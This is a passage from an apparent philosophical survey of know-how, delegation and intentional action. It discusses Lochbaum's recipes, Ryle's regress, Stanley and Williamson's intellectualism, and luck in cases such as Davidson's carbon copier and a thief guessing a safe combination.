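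| | Dan makes the noodles | Tony makes the noodles |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe that Dan needs | one for making noodles | one for striking the bargain |
| Acts that Dan must believe he can perform | those involved in making noodles | those involved in striking the bargain |
| What Dan must believe about Tony | nothing | that Tony will intend to make them, and that there is a recipe by which he can |

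Dan doesn't have to know which recipe Tony will use. In the notation of the lottery example, Dan's belief has the form Believe(Dan, ∃R ...), with the recipe left open. That is enough for him to delegate the job, though not to make the noodles himself. Similarly, Ann can have a locksmith open her safe without learning the combination. She has to know how to hire one, and she has to describe the safe well enough for the locksmith to find it. She may therefore still have to identify a parameter, but to give instructions rather than to dial.

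Dan's plan can be complete before Tony has settled on a recipe. Tony may also contract out part of the job, as Dan might pay his son five dollars to chop the onions. Someone eventually has to perform basic-level actions, but the person who started the chain may know nothing about them.

The delegator also takes on a commitment. Dan intends that Tony be able to make the noodles, so he must not knowingly do anything that would prevent this, and should be willing to help Tony find a place to hang them to dry. Similarly, in an example from Grosz and Kraus, if Kate expects a mechanic to change the oil in a car on Monday afternoon, she can't also intend to drive the car to a meeting then.

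Tony has no corresponding commitment to the lasagna, which is why Grosz and Kraus do not count contracting out as collaboration. If Tony notices that Dan has forgotten to buy cheese, their agreement gives him no reason to mention it, but Kate has a reason because she and Dan have a SharedPlan for the whole dinner.

In the compressor example, the expert has an apprentice remove the flywheel. The apprentice doesn't know how, so the expert has to supply the recipe. The apprentice only needs to be able to follow it, which is close to what Lespérance and colleagues call "dumb knowing how". Someone who hires a mechanic doesn't have to supply a recipe, but depends on the mechanic to have one.

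Grosz and Kraus admit that GTD looks too strong, since it leaves the contractor no chance to refuse and assumes a great deal of knowledge about recipes. They reply that their plans require the delegator only to *believe* that GTD holds. The delegator may be wrong, so Dan's plan can be complete even if Tony has never made noodles, although dinner will then be delayed.

The definitions don't explain how Dan could come to believe that Tony can do the job. Someone who lacks a recipe often can't judge well whether another person has a good one, so Dan may have to rely on what others tell him. A theory of delegation therefore also needs an account of statements about who knows what. Davis worked on such an account, building on a project with Morgenstern that started from a benchmark problem Morgenstern had proposed. In Davis's view, a speaker should ideally be able to tell a hearer about the world,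 about events, including earlier conversations, and about what anyone knows, including themselves. Dan could then learn from Kate that Tony knows how to make noodles, even if neither Dan nor Kate does.

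## Is knowing how to do something just knowing facts about it?

The apprentice learned how to remove the flywheel by learning that two screws hold it to the shaft and that it pulls off once they are loose. The has-recipe condition treats know-how for every complex act as a belief that performing certain component acts under certain constraints is a way of doing it. It is therefore a form of intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. If intellectualism is wrong, an agent could meet the condition and still not know how to perform the act, and an expert could not always supply the missing know-how by stating a recipe.

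Philosophers had a close counterpart of has.recipe well before Lochbaum. According to Pavese's *Know-How, Action, and Luck*, Goldman held in 1970 that anyone who does something intentionally has an action plan, which is a set of beliefs that they would, or might, do it by performing certain basic acts.

### Ryle's regress

For decades most philosophers rejected intellectualism, largely because of Ryle's *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). Ryle imagined a clever chess player passing on every rule and maxim they can think of to a stupid opponent. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, because they might not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Teaching the opponent a further truth about how to apply the maxims would only give them one more truth to apply.

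Ryle developed this thought into a regress argument. One reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* has these premises:

1. Anyone who performs an action uses knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform an action is knowing some fact.
3. To use knowledge of a fact, one has to consider that fact.
4. Considering a fact is an action.

Suppose a cook makes an omelette. The cook uses know-how (premise 1), which is knowledge of a fact (premise 2), such as that one beats the eggs before heating them. The cook has to consider this fact (premise 3), and considering it is another action (premise 4). The cook must therefore know how to consider the fact, which means knowing a further fact, which the cook must consider too. This regress never ends, so the cook would never start cooking. Since people do make omelettes, at least one premise is false, and Ryle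 rejected premise 2.

### Does considering a fact take know-how?

Carl Ginet in 1975, and Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson in 2001, blamed the other premises. People digest food without knowing how to, and a clumsy man who trips isn't using knowledge of how to trip, though a clown who trips on purpose is. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only for intentional actions. With that restriction, the regress continues only if considering a fact is always intentional. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red, but does not have to consider that fact intentionally.

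Ginet also rejected premise 3. In his example, someone leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door, using their knowledge that this opens it without stating that fact to themselves. Stanley and Williamson quote this example in *Skill* (2017), which also notes that an outfielder knows *when* to raise the mitt and acts on this knowledge as automatically as on knowing how to catch.

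This reply defeats the argument as stated. The philosopher Alva Noë suggested that people might consider facts intentionally but unconsciously. That is possible, but nobody has given a good reason to think it happens every time someone uses what they know.

The argument has a stronger form, however, because Ryle was concerned with intelligent action, and an action can be intelligent without being intentional. Remembering to check the blind spot, for example, is intelligent even if the driver did not decide to remember. Weatherson restated the regress on this basis in 2017. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and applying the right fact is an intelligent performance, then applying a fact takes know-how after all.

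Cath (2019) reports in *Knowing How* that philosophers still dispute whether any version of Ryle's regress argument works. One reply is that the process of selecting and applying facts is automatic and not itself intelligent. Stanley also points out that if using a fact takes know-how, using know-how should take more know-how, so Ryle would face the same regress.

These replies seem to show that intellectualism doesn't make action impossible. A planning program runs its recipes with a procedure that needs no recipe of its own. But the comparison also supports Ryle's point about chess, since two programs with the same stored maxims may play very differently if one has a better procedure for choosing among them. If that procedure is part of knowing how to play well, know-how is more than a stock of facts. If it isn't, the stupid player already knows how to play well and merely fails to do so,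 which is hard to believe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, much of the recent debate misunderstands Ryle. In the 1945 address, Ryle did want to show that know-how can't be defined in terms of knowledge of facts, but he also argued that an intelligent act need not include a separate act of considering rules. Ginet's example of the door supports that second claim.

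### Knowing a way to do it

Stanley and Williamson's own view is that to know how to do something is to know, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for oneself to do it. Leaving out one qualification, their analysis is:

KnowHow(S, φ) ↔ ∃w Know(S, w is a way for S to φ)

This has the same form as the formula for knowing *what* the combination of a safe is, with "there is" outside "know". Knowing one way is enough, so a person who knows a single recipe for pasta knows how to make pasta.

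Their main argument was grammatical. "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has the same structure as "Hannah knows where to find a nickel", which is true if she knows a fact that answers the question of where to find one, so "knows how" should work the same way. Critics reply that other languages describe know-how differently. The French "Marie sait nager" is literally "Marie knows to swim", and Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, that never takes a question or a "that" clause.

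Pavese, in *Skill in Epistemology II*, answers that a "how" question can be about how people in general do something or about how to do it oneself. A Russian speaker can say that John knows how to play the piano but can't play it, and mean that John knows how one plays. Knowing how to play it *oneself* could still be knowing a fact. Pavese nonetheless thinks the best case for intellectualism is not linguistic.

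Neither side has said much about what a "way" is, as Kent Bach complained in a review of Stanley's 2011 book *Know-How*. The same complaint applies to Lochbaum's definition, which takes the set of recipes for an act as given.

### The practical mode of presentation

The analysis so far is too easy to satisfy. Suppose you can't swim, and an instructor points to a swimmer and says, "You could swim that way too." The instructor is right and you believe it. You now know, of a certain way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim, but you might still drown if you fell into the pool. Rusu makes the same point about football in *Practical Modes of Presentation*, where knowing that you should kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

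Stanley and Williamson therefore added that one must know the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, where a mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. Ben, for example, could think of the same act as dialing the first safe's combination or as dialing the second's. On their view, you and the swimmer may know the same fact about the same way of swimming, but you think of that way as "what that person is doing", while the swimmer thinks of it in a way that guides the swimmer's own movements.

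The added clause has to exclude the person at the poolside and explain why people who know how to do something can usually do it, without itself relying on know-how. If thinking of swimming "practically" just means thinking of it as people who know how to swim do, the analysis is circular. Koethe raised this worry in 2002, and other critics found the notion obscure because Stanley and Williamson gave few details.

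Stanley later tried to do without the clause by distinguishing two meanings of "You could swim that way": that you could do it now, or that you could after training. Only the second is true of you at the poolside, whereas a person who knows how to swim knows the first. Glick replied with the case of a skilled swimmer who loses her memory of how she swims. Her body is unchanged, so when she sees a recording of herself, she learns that this is a way she could swim now. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on know-how concludes that she still would not know how to swim in the relevant sense, and might drown.

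Pavese models practical ways of thinking on computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that the system can execute and combines them. Unlike the person at the poolside, someone who thinks of swimming practically thinks of it through instructions they can carry out, so they are able to swim.

This is close to Moore's requirement of an executable description, especially with Haas's addition that the description must use commands the agent's body can execute. "That way of swimming" identifies the right way to swim, but not in commands that a beginner's body can execute.

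Pavese's proposal makes the clause much less obscure, but it creates a problem for intellectualism, because one can't have the practical thought without being able to perform the operations. An intellectualist can say that the ability is needed to grasp the fact, and that know-how is still knowledge of the fact. A follower of Ryle can say that the ability distinguishes the swimmer from you. Both views make the same predictions about who can swim.

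### Know-how without ability, and ability without know-how

It seems possible to know how to do something without being able to do it, though followers of Ryle often identify know-how with an ability. Stanley and Williamson give the example of a master pianist who has lost both arms and so can't play, but still knows how to. They also describe a ski instructor who knows how to perform a difficult stunt and can teach it but has never been able to do it.

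A common reply uses Katherine Hawley's 2003 proposal that knowing how to do something requires that one would succeed if one tried in the relevant circumstances, which are usually normal ones and may differ from the actual ones. The pianist would succeed in circumstances that include having arms. Wang's operator for knowing how allows for such cases similarly, through a condition that need not hold now.

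Hawley's idea doesn't help with the instructor, who could not perform the stunt even at her best. Pavese replies that the instructor knows how *one* performs it but not how to perform it *herself*. Stanley says she knows how she ought to do it, but not a way in which she could. In terms of recipes, she has one for the stunt but can't perform some of its component acts. By Lochbaum's definitions, she meets the has-recipe condition for the stunt as a whole but can't have a full plan for doing it herself.

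John Bengson and Marc Moffett devised a harder example. Louis knows a procedure for finding any digit of π and knows how to apply it, but no human could carry the computation as far as the 10⁴⁶th digit, so he would not succeed in any normal circumstances. If the circumstances may include superhuman powers of computation, his ability to find that digit amounts to little more than having the procedure and being able to do each step, which an intellectualist can readily accept.

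Hawley gives an example in the opposite direction. Susie annoys Joe whenever she tries to, and she thinks her smoking annoys him. But it is the way she taps the cigarette pack when she smokes that he can't stand, and he doesn't mind the smoke.

| Person | Can do it now? | Could do it in normal circumstances? | Knows how? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist without arms | no | yes | yes |
| Ski instructor | no | no | disputed |
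| Louis | no | no | yes, according to Bengson and Moffett |
| Susie | yes | yes | no |

Susie's case is a problem for the view that know-how is just reliable success. She reliably annoys Joe, but her belief about how to do it is false, and she would stop succeeding if she gave up smoking and left ashtrays about instead. Most philosophers on both sides of the debate conclude that know-how goes with the ability to do something *intentionally*, though they disagree about whether that ability has to be explained by beliefs about how to do the thing.

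### Recipes that are true by luck

Lochbaum's has-recipe condition requires belief, while most intellectualists require knowledge. The difference matters when someone has the right recipe by luck. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 work, most philosophers have agreed that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge if it is true only by luck.

In a 2011 example from Cath, Charlie wants to change a light bulb but has never seen the end of one. He reads the instructions in *The Idiot's Guide to Everyday Jobs*. Its disgruntled author deliberately filled the book with misleading instructions, but in Charlie's copy alone, a computer error at the printer's replaced the entry on light bulbs with random text that happens to be correct. Cath judges that Charlie now knows how to change a bulb, but doesn't know that the method in the book is a way to change one, because he is right only by luck. If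 both judgments are correct, know-how is not ordinary knowledge of facts.

Stanley objects that the same reasoning would show that knowing where to buy a bulb isn't knowing a fact, though it surely is. If Charlie had found out where to buy one by the same kind of luck, people would be just as inclined to say that he knew where to buy it. Cath answers that this shows at most that one of the two judgments about Charlie is mistaken, not which one. Cath's later view, revisionary intellectualism, still treats know-how as a kind of knowledge of facts, but a kind that a person can gain by luck.

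Carter and Pritchard take a position in between. They deny that Charlie knows how in the original story, where the instructions are correct only because of a printing error. But they argue that if the guide were reliable and Charlie happened to pick it from a shelf where every other guide was a fake, he would know how to change the bulb but still not know the corresponding fact.

Pavese doubts that judgments about such cases can settle the matter, and a survey experiment on them had mixed results. It sounds contradictory to say that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but doesn't know that he has to unscrew the old one. People are also less inclined to say that someone who learned by luck knows how to do something when the stakes are high, as when a surgeon happens to pick the one sound textbook among hundreds and masters its account of a dangerous operation.

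Pavese argues that know-how explains why people succeed when they act intentionally, and that a good explanation of success can't depend on a belief that could too easily have been false. The belief involved in know-how therefore can't be true by luck, plausibly in the same way that knowledge can't.

This argument may not apply to Charlie. He was lucky to get the instructions, but he will now change the next ten bulbs correctly, and his belief explains this well enough. The luck matters more if someone wants to rely on him for other jobs, such as wiring a socket, because he will turn to the same book. So an agent that delegates, like Dan with his noodles, has reason to care how a contractor got a recipe, even though a true belief is enough for a single act.

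Philosophers also dispute whether know-how needs justification. Suppose someone tells Charlie, truthfully, that the author filled the book with false instructions. He may no longer be justified in believing the method works, although he would still change the bulb correctly if he tried. Carter and Navarro argue that misleading evidence can take away knowledge of a fact but not know-how, and Pavese has replied to them. Whoever is right, if Charlie stops believing the method works, he fails the has-recipe condition and will look for another book.

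### Where recipes run out

People can write down a good deal of what they know how to do. The instructions for the flywheel or for a light bulb are useful to strangers, which fits the intellectualist account. The account also explains how someone can have the abilities an act requires and still not know how to do it. In an example of Pavese's, Miriam, blind from birth, learns an algebraic version of the rules of chess without having heard of the game. When she regains her sight and sees a chessboard, she can match the algebra to the pieces in two ways, one of which swaps the king and the queen. She can follow either set of rules perfectly, but she doesn't know how to play chess until someone tells her which set is chess. She lacks one fact, which has.recipe covers by requiring the agent to believe that the recipe is a recipe for *this act*.

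Other know-how is too open-ended to write out in full. Pavese discusses a babysitter who knows how to handle all sorts of children but has no detailed plan for each. The babysitter may have general beliefs, such as how to find out what calms a particular child, and form specific ones on the spot. Pavese therefore also defends a weaker claim, that know-how requires at least the ability to form a true belief about what to do when the time comes. An agent like the babysitter can work from an incomplete recipe if it knows how to fill in the gaps.

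Instructions also take skill to follow. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, notes that a person following instructions must know what a screw and a screwdriver are and how to use the screwdriver. More instructions could explain these things, but they must end, as recipes do, in things the person can simply do. This is why telling someone a safe's combination works, but telling them how to swim does not. In Poston's example, Mark knows how John could swim and tells him, but John does not learn how to swim from being told.

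Practiced skills seem to depend partly on something other than remembered facts. After surgeons removed parts of patient HM's brain to treat his epilepsy, he could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a five-pointed star that he could see only in a mirror. This suggests that motor skill has its own system in the brain. But someone had to tell HM the task at each trial before he could do it, so his skill alone was not enough for him to perform it on purpose.

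Experts can even be wrong about their own methods. Ball players who catch well move their gaze ahead of the ball, but believe they watch it the whole time. A beginner who followed their description would be using the wrong recipe. Pavese replies that the players may also have true beliefs about how they catch that they don't put into words. Similarly, Stanley imagines a punch-drunk boxer who can only act out his method and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw." The boxer states a fact, but his words are of little use to anyone who can't already make those movements.

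Lochbaum's definition reflects this division. Its clause for complex acts requires a belief, as an intellectualist would expect, while its clause for basic-level actions requires an ability, which is closer to Ryle's view. Moore treated skills as physical preconditions, outside the theory of knowledge.

Even at this level, Lochbaum requires one belief, that the action is basic-level for the agent. Kieran Setiya uses an example to test whether know-how requires such a belief. A woman's paralyzed arm has healed, but she doesn't believe it has. She tries to clench her fist and succeeds. Setiya holds that she clenched it intentionally and knew how to all along, without believing she could. Pavese denies that she did it intentionally. She argues that basic actions must be ones an agent can use in planning, and that the woman can't plan to clench her fist twice if she doesn't believe she can clench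 it once.

Pavese's argument is a good reason for a theory of planning to keep the belief, since a planning agent has to choose among the actions it thinks it can perform. The argument is less convincing about know-how, because a doctor who tells the woman that her arm has healed does not seem to be teaching her how to clench her fist.

An action can also become basic-level as a person learns. A child learning to tie a shoelace needs a recipe with several steps and has to remember their order. After some years the child can do it at will, and by Lochbaum's definition the recipe is then empty. The steps may by then be hard to recall, and an adult who wants to teach the knot often has to tie it slowly and watch their own hands.

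## Must an agent know how to do something in order to do it intentionally?

Philosophers who disagree about what know-how is mostly agree that nobody can do something intentionally without knowing how to do it. A more disputed claim concerns what agents know while they are acting. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and know it without having to observe themselves. For any agent S and act φ, the two claims are:

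```
Know-how claim:     if S φs intentionally, then S knows how to φ
Anscombe's claim:   if S is φ-ing intentionally, then S knows that S is φ-ing
```

Suppose a cook who knows how to make omelettes is making one on an unfamiliar stove and doubts that the attempt is working. If it is working, the know-how claim allows that the cook is making an omelette intentionally, while Anscombe's claim, on a simple reading, rules this out.

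Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, describes the claim that intentional action requires know-how as a mainstream view and cites a paper by Kieran Setiya as dissenting from it. Pavese (2021), in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*, lists the same paper among those that accept the claim.

### Why the know-how claim covers only intentional action

Susie reliably annoys Joe, but she wrongly thinks her smoking is what annoys him. Her case shows that people can do something, even reliably, without knowing how to do it. As Cath explains, most philosophers respond by claiming only that people must know how to do what they do intentionally. Susie is not a counterexample to this claim, because she doesn't annoy Joe intentionally.

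Whether an agent does something intentionally depends on how one describes her action. Pavese notes that Lois Lane might intentionally kiss Superman without intentionally kissing Clark Kent. Similarly, Susie smokes intentionally and annoys Joe by doing so, but her action is not intentional under the description "annoying Joe".

A false belief about one's method doesn't always prevent intentional action. Kearl (2023), in *What we know when we act*, describes Billy, a competent cyclist. To turn a bicycle right, one normally starts by steering left, but most cyclists say that one starts by steering right. Billy says this too, yet he starts his own right turns by steering left. Kearl holds that Billy turns right intentionally, because he has knowledge that guides his movements even though he can't state it.

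Both Billy and Susie would give the wrong recipe if asked, but they seem to differ in what guides them. If Billy's bicycle began to tip, he would correct it in the right way, whereas if Joe stayed calm, Susie would blow more smoke, not tap harder.

### The carbon copier

The best-known objection to Anscombe's claim comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Someone writes heavily on a stack of carbon paper, trying to make ten legible copies. The writer doesn't believe with any confidence that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet, but it is. Davidson thought the writer was certainly making ten copies intentionally. If so, Anscombe's claim is false, since one can't know what one doesn't believe.

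Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that the answer depends on how one fills in the story. Kirley distinguishes their two versions:

- **The ordinary copier** can try again. He writes on the top sheet, checks how many copies came out, removes those, and repeats the procedure with the rest of the stack.
- **The desperate copier** has only one attempt.

The ordinary copier knows that he is making ten copies even if he doubts that the first attempt will be enough. "Making ten copies" describes an action in progress, and such a description can be true even when the action is going badly. A driver who has taken a wrong turn is still driving to your house, and knows it. On this reading, the ordinary copier acts intentionally and is not a counterexample to Anscombe's claim.

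Thompson and Small concede that the desperate copier doesn't know that he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally. Thompson compares him to someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins. Their reply therefore saves Anscombe's claim only if one rejects Davidson's judgment that the copier makes the ten copies intentionally.

Pavese keeps Davidson's judgment and changes what the agent has to know. The copier doesn't know that he will succeed, but he may know that pressing hard is *sufficiently likely* to produce ten copies. Pavese relies on Sarah Moss's view that degrees of confidence can amount to knowledge. The resulting condition is:

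If S successfully and intentionally φs, then S knows, for some means ψ, that S is sufficiently likely to φ by ψ-ing.

How likely the means must be to succeed depends on the task. Pavese allows that a baseball player who fails nineteen times out of twenty may still hit the ball intentionally on the twentieth. This condition is easier to defend than Anscombe's claim about what one is doing, but it is about a means to the end and its chances of success.

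Davidson's writer may not know how to make ten copies at once, which also raises a question about the know-how claim. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, suggest that he at least knows how to press hard and move the pen, which are possible means of making them. But the know-how claim requires knowing how to make the copies, and someone can know how to perform the steps without knowing how they combine to produce the result.

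### Can agents always tell what they are doing?

In *Practical Knowledge and Luminosity*, Piñeros Glasscock argues against a stronger version of Anscombe's claim, on which people who act intentionally also know that they are acting intentionally. The paper adapts Timothy Williamson's argument that hardly any condition is "luminous", meaning that anyone in the condition is in a position to know that they are in it. The argument doesn't depend on judgments about unusual cases like the copier.

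In the example, Sisyphus is washing a floor with water that gets steadily dirtier. At first he is cleaning the floor intentionally, but by the end he is only moving dirty water around. The change from one moment to the next is too small for him to notice. If he were cleaning intentionally now but not a moment later, his belief that he was doing so now would be right only by luck, and so would not be knowledge. Write I(t) for "Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning the floor at time t" and C(t) for "he is cleaning it at time t":

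```
Stronger claim:                     Beddor and Pavese's claim:
  I(t) → Know I(t)                    I(t) → Know C(t)
  Know I(t) → I(t+1)                  Know C(t) → C(t+1)
  therefore I(t) → I(t+1)             therefore I(t) → C(t+1)
```

One can repeat this conclusion for every moment. Since Sisyphus cleans intentionally at the start, he must still be doing so at the end, which is false. Piñeros Glasscock concludes that people can act intentionally without being in a position to know that they are doing so.

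Beddor and Pavese's *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity* answers the anti-luminosity argument by requiring only that agents who act intentionally know what they are doing. If Sisyphus is intentionally cleaning, it follows that he is still cleaning a moment later, but not that he is still doing so intentionally, so the requirement can't be applied again. Near the end he may still be removing a little dirt, but only by luck.

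This answer doesn't stop the repetition for acts that one can do only intentionally, because for those acts C(t+1) implies I(t+1). Greeting someone might be such an act. Beddor and Pavese therefore deny that there are any such acts, and say instead that some acts always come with an intention.

### Successes that usually fail

In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2022) argue that even the weaker claim is false. Their main example avoids the objection that the copier was merely lucky. In 2003 the baseball player Albert Pujols got a base hit in about 36 percent of his official attempts, when the average was about 26 percent. Suppose he swings with great skill and correctly believes that he is getting a hit. Shepherd and Carter judge that he gets the hit intentionally, because it results from his control over the swing. But he doesn't know that he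 is getting one, because he fails about two times out of three when he tries in the same way.

Some philosophers conclude that intentional action tolerates much more failure than knowledge does. Their examples include cracking an egg without spilling any and shaving over a rough patch without drawing blood. Kelsaa reaches the same conclusion without relying on counterexamples, arguing that different factors set the thresholds for intentional action and for knowledge.

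Appealing to actions in progress doesn't help here. Small requires agents to know that success would not be an accident and that failure would be, but Pujols can fail without any accident or mistake.

In another reply, Kirley suggests that a player may be unable to choose the right means intelligently when success depends on what an opponent is about to do. This might cover a batter facing a pitcher, but it doesn't cover golf, where no opponent interferes and professionals still sink only a little over half of their putts from eight feet.

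Pavese's condition handles these cases better, since Pujols may know that his swing is sufficiently likely to produce a hit. Shepherd and Carter object with Ticha, a basketball player who makes half of her shots from some spot but thinks she makes only a quarter of them. They argue that she can score intentionally even though her belief about her chances is false. But Pavese could answer that Ticha still knows she is sufficiently likely to score, since a one-in-four chance may be enough in basketball.

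Their other example, Marcus, is harder to answer. He makes about 35 percent of his shots but is sure that every one will go in. Nothing in the story suggests that he has good grounds for any estimate of his chances, yet some of his baskets seem as intentional as Ticha's.

### Does control require knowledge?

The dispute about Pujols is partly about control, which both sides regard as necessary for intentional action. Pavese uses it to argue that acting intentionally requires knowledge of how to perform the act:

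1. If an action is intentional, it is under the agent's control.
2. If a success is too lucky, it is not under the agent's control.
3. If an action rests on a belief about how to perform it that is true only by luck, its success is too lucky.
4. Such an action is therefore not intentional.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Pavese counts a success as too lucky if the agent fails in many of the similar situations in which they try. An archer who knows how to hit a target will still miss in some of them, for example because of a gust of wind. An archer whose belief about how to hit it is true by luck will also miss in the situations where that belief is false.

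This shows that the lucky archer misses more often, but not that they miss often enough to fail the standard. The standard also seems to count against the baseball player who fails nineteen times out of twenty, though Pavese allows that this player can succeed intentionally. One could avoid the conflict by counting situations as similar only when they involve the same pitch and swing, but then a lucky belief might pass the test too.

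Beddor and Pavese go further and define control in terms of knowledge. Someone is in control of φ-ing if and only if they know that they are φ-ing, and know it by exercising their knowledge of how to φ. In their example, the goddess Artemis shoots at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. Her arrow goes through the statue and hits a real deer behind it. She doesn't know that she is shooting a deer, and hitting it is not under her control.

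Carter and Shepherd, in *Intentional action and knowledge-centred theories of control*, change the example so that Artemis sees ten real deer and shoots one, but invisible force fields protect the other nine. She could easily have chosen a deer she couldn't hit. On a common view, that risk prevents her from knowing that she is shooting a deer, yet her shot seems fully controlled.

Beddor and Pavese could deny that Artemis is in control, but then a dancer doing familiar steps would not be in control either if a maniac on the other side of the world were tossing a coin to decide whether to blow up the planet. They could also say that Artemis does know, but that would not explain the case of the golfer Justin Rose, who in one season made 43 percent of his putts from ten to fifteen feet. Rose is among the best at this and clearly exercises control, but he misses too often to know that a putt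 is going in.

Carter and Shepherd also suspect that the definition is circular. Exercising know-how seems to involve carrying out an intention in the right way. If a speaker intends to knock over a glass and becomes so nervous about it that their trembling hand knocks it over, the intention caused the result in the wrong way. The natural explanation of the right way is that the agent was in control, but control is what the definition was supposed to explain.

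### Flukes and surprises

Kirley also rejects Anscombe's claim as people usually understand it, but keeps the know-how claim. Kirley mainly argues that a success can surprise an agent without being a fluke. A dancer with stage fright may be astonished to get through a difficult move she has mastered in practice, but she still performs it intentionally. Conversely, suppose you win a game if you roll anything except the number you named on a six-sided die. Winning won't surprise you, since your chance is five in six, but you don't win intentionally.

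On Kirley's account, a success is a fluke when it doesn't come from know-how, and agents can have know-how without knowing that they have it. Michelle, who hasn't practiced for years, wonders whether she still knows how to play the Moonlight Sonata. If she plays it, she did know how, although she wasn't sure. The desperate copier may likewise know how to make ten copies without knowing that he does. He chooses a sensible method for his circumstances and carries it out with the skill he would use to make five copies. If he makes ten, his know-how explains the success.

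This answers the objection that the copier knew only how to perform the steps, at least if he can reliably press that hard. If the result depended on a burst of strength he could not repeat, it would be closer to a fluke.

Kirley contrasts the copier with Peter, a chess player who knows that exactly one of two procedures will force checkmate but can't remember which. Short of time, he picks one arbitrarily and wins. Kirley judges that Peter didn't checkmate his opponent intentionally, because his choice was right but not smart. Peter is closer to knowing how than someone who knows only that some procedure would work, but he still doesn't know how.

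### What people judge in experiments

Most of these arguments rest on philosophers' judgments about cases. Pavese and colleagues tested whether other people share them, in five online experiments with US participants. Each participant read one story about an agent who acted on a belief that was true either by luck or in the normal way. Participants then rated three statements from −50 (strongly disagree) to 50 (strongly agree): that the agent knew a relevant fact, knew how to do the act, and did it intentionally.

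In one story, Alvin wants to congratulate whoever got a promotion. He wrongly thinks that Ed got it and that a certain e-mail address is Ed's. Susan got the promotion and the address is hers, so his message reaches the right person. In the lottery experiment, Alvin wants to lose an office lottery with a million numbers. In one version he relies on the odds, and in the other he has a reliable tip about which number will win. In another case, a desert guide leads travelers toward a mirage and happens to find water there. In the last, a spy has to send a signal at exactly 4 p.m. and relies on a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier.

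The table gives the average ratings, with the normal version of each story first and the lucky version second:

| Story | Participants | "Knows how" | "Did it intentionally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail and two similar stories | 478 | 40 / 4 | 43 / −10 |
| Losing a lottery | 157 | 39 / −7 | 44 / 2 |
| Guide in the desert | 159 | 18 / −19 | 28 / −11 |
| Spy with a stopped clock | 157 | 44 / 40 | 44 / 14 |
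| Same spy, reworded question | 158 | 46 / 31 | 46 / 12 |

Luck lowered ratings of intentional action in every experiment, and ratings of know-how in all but the first spy experiment, where the small difference was not statistically significant. Pavese and colleagues suspected that participants had taken the know-how question to be about what the spy could usually do. When they asked whether she knew how to send the signal on Tuesday using her device, luck lowered the know-how ratings too, though less than it lowered ratings of intentional action.

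These results count against the view that know-how and intentional action are plainly compatible with lucky beliefs, but they don't show that luck rules out either one. On average, participants still mildly agreed that the spy with the stopped clock had intentionally sent the signal on time, and agreed more strongly that she knew how to do so.

The experiments also don't separate knowledge from control very well. A tip about the winning number gives Alvin both knowledge and the power to lose on purpose. To test whether knowledge explains the ratings, the researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect runs through other measured variables. In the first experiment, ratings for knowledge and know-how together accounted for about 11 points of the drop in ratings for intentional action, leaving about 40 points unexplained. In the lottery experiment,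 the figures were about 15 and 11. Since participants answered all three questions together, the method can't establish that their views about knowledge caused their views about intentional action.

In an earlier experiment by Carter, Pritchard and Shepherd, a character named Charlie happens to pick the only sound repair manual from a shelf of fakes. Participants tended to agree that he knew how to change a light bulb, but also that he knew the method was a way to change one. People may therefore be less troubled by luck in finding a good source than by luck in a belief that rests on a mistake.

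### A lucky guess at the safe

Suppose a thief has time for one attempt at a safe with a million possible combinations, dials a sequence at random, and opens it. On Anscombe's claim, the thief didn't open it intentionally, because while dialing they didn't know that they were opening the safe. The know-how claim gives the same result, because the thief knew how to dial but not how to open this safe. A one-in-a-million chance is surely not "sufficiently likely" by Pavese's condition.

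The answer is harder to explain by the odds alone. Ann knows that the last number is 33 or 44, so if she can try only once, she has an even chance of opening the safe, which is better than Pujols's chance of a hit. If his chance is high enough for him to hit intentionally, it is hard to see why hers isn't high enough too. Yet she is in almost the same position as Peter at the chessboard, and Kirley's reasoning implies that she doesn't open the safe intentionally either.

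Pujols's skill raises his chance of success, while nothing Ann knows favors 33 over 44. Shepherd and Carter can accept this difference, since they explain intentional action by control. The difference also suggests that an account requiring some probability of success needs a further condition on where that probability comes from.

Some people will still say that the thief opened the safe intentionally, because the thief wanted to open it and tried to, and the dialing worked in the way the thief hoped. According to Kearl, many philosophers hold that an action is intentional if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. These philosophers must either accept that the thief's success was intentional or explain what was wrong with the way it came about. Kirley allows that there may be a looser sense of "intentionally" that fits a lucky win. The experiments don't settle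 the matter, because every agent in them had a belief about what would work, while the thief only hoped to succeed.

With enough time, however, a thief could open the safe intentionally without knowing the combination in advance. At ten seconds a sequence, trying all million combinations would take about 116 days. Like the ordinary copier, this thief would know all along that they were opening the safe. The same is true of Ann if she can try both numbers, since luck then affects only how soon the safe opens.

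## Can an agent intend what it does not yet know how to do?

People often intend to do things they don't yet know how to do. Someone who has never held a violin can intend to learn the instrument, and someone who has never made bouillabaisse can decide on Monday to cook it on Saturday. If intending to do something required a complete recipe, down to basic-level actions, neither intention would be possible. People would also lose their usual reason for looking for a recipe, which is that they already intend to act.

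An agent can't intend to do something if it has no idea how to do it. A person can wish to live to two hundred, for example, but can hardly intend to. A theory of intention therefore has to determine how much an agent must know when it forms an intention and how much it can learn later.

### Intentions as partial plans

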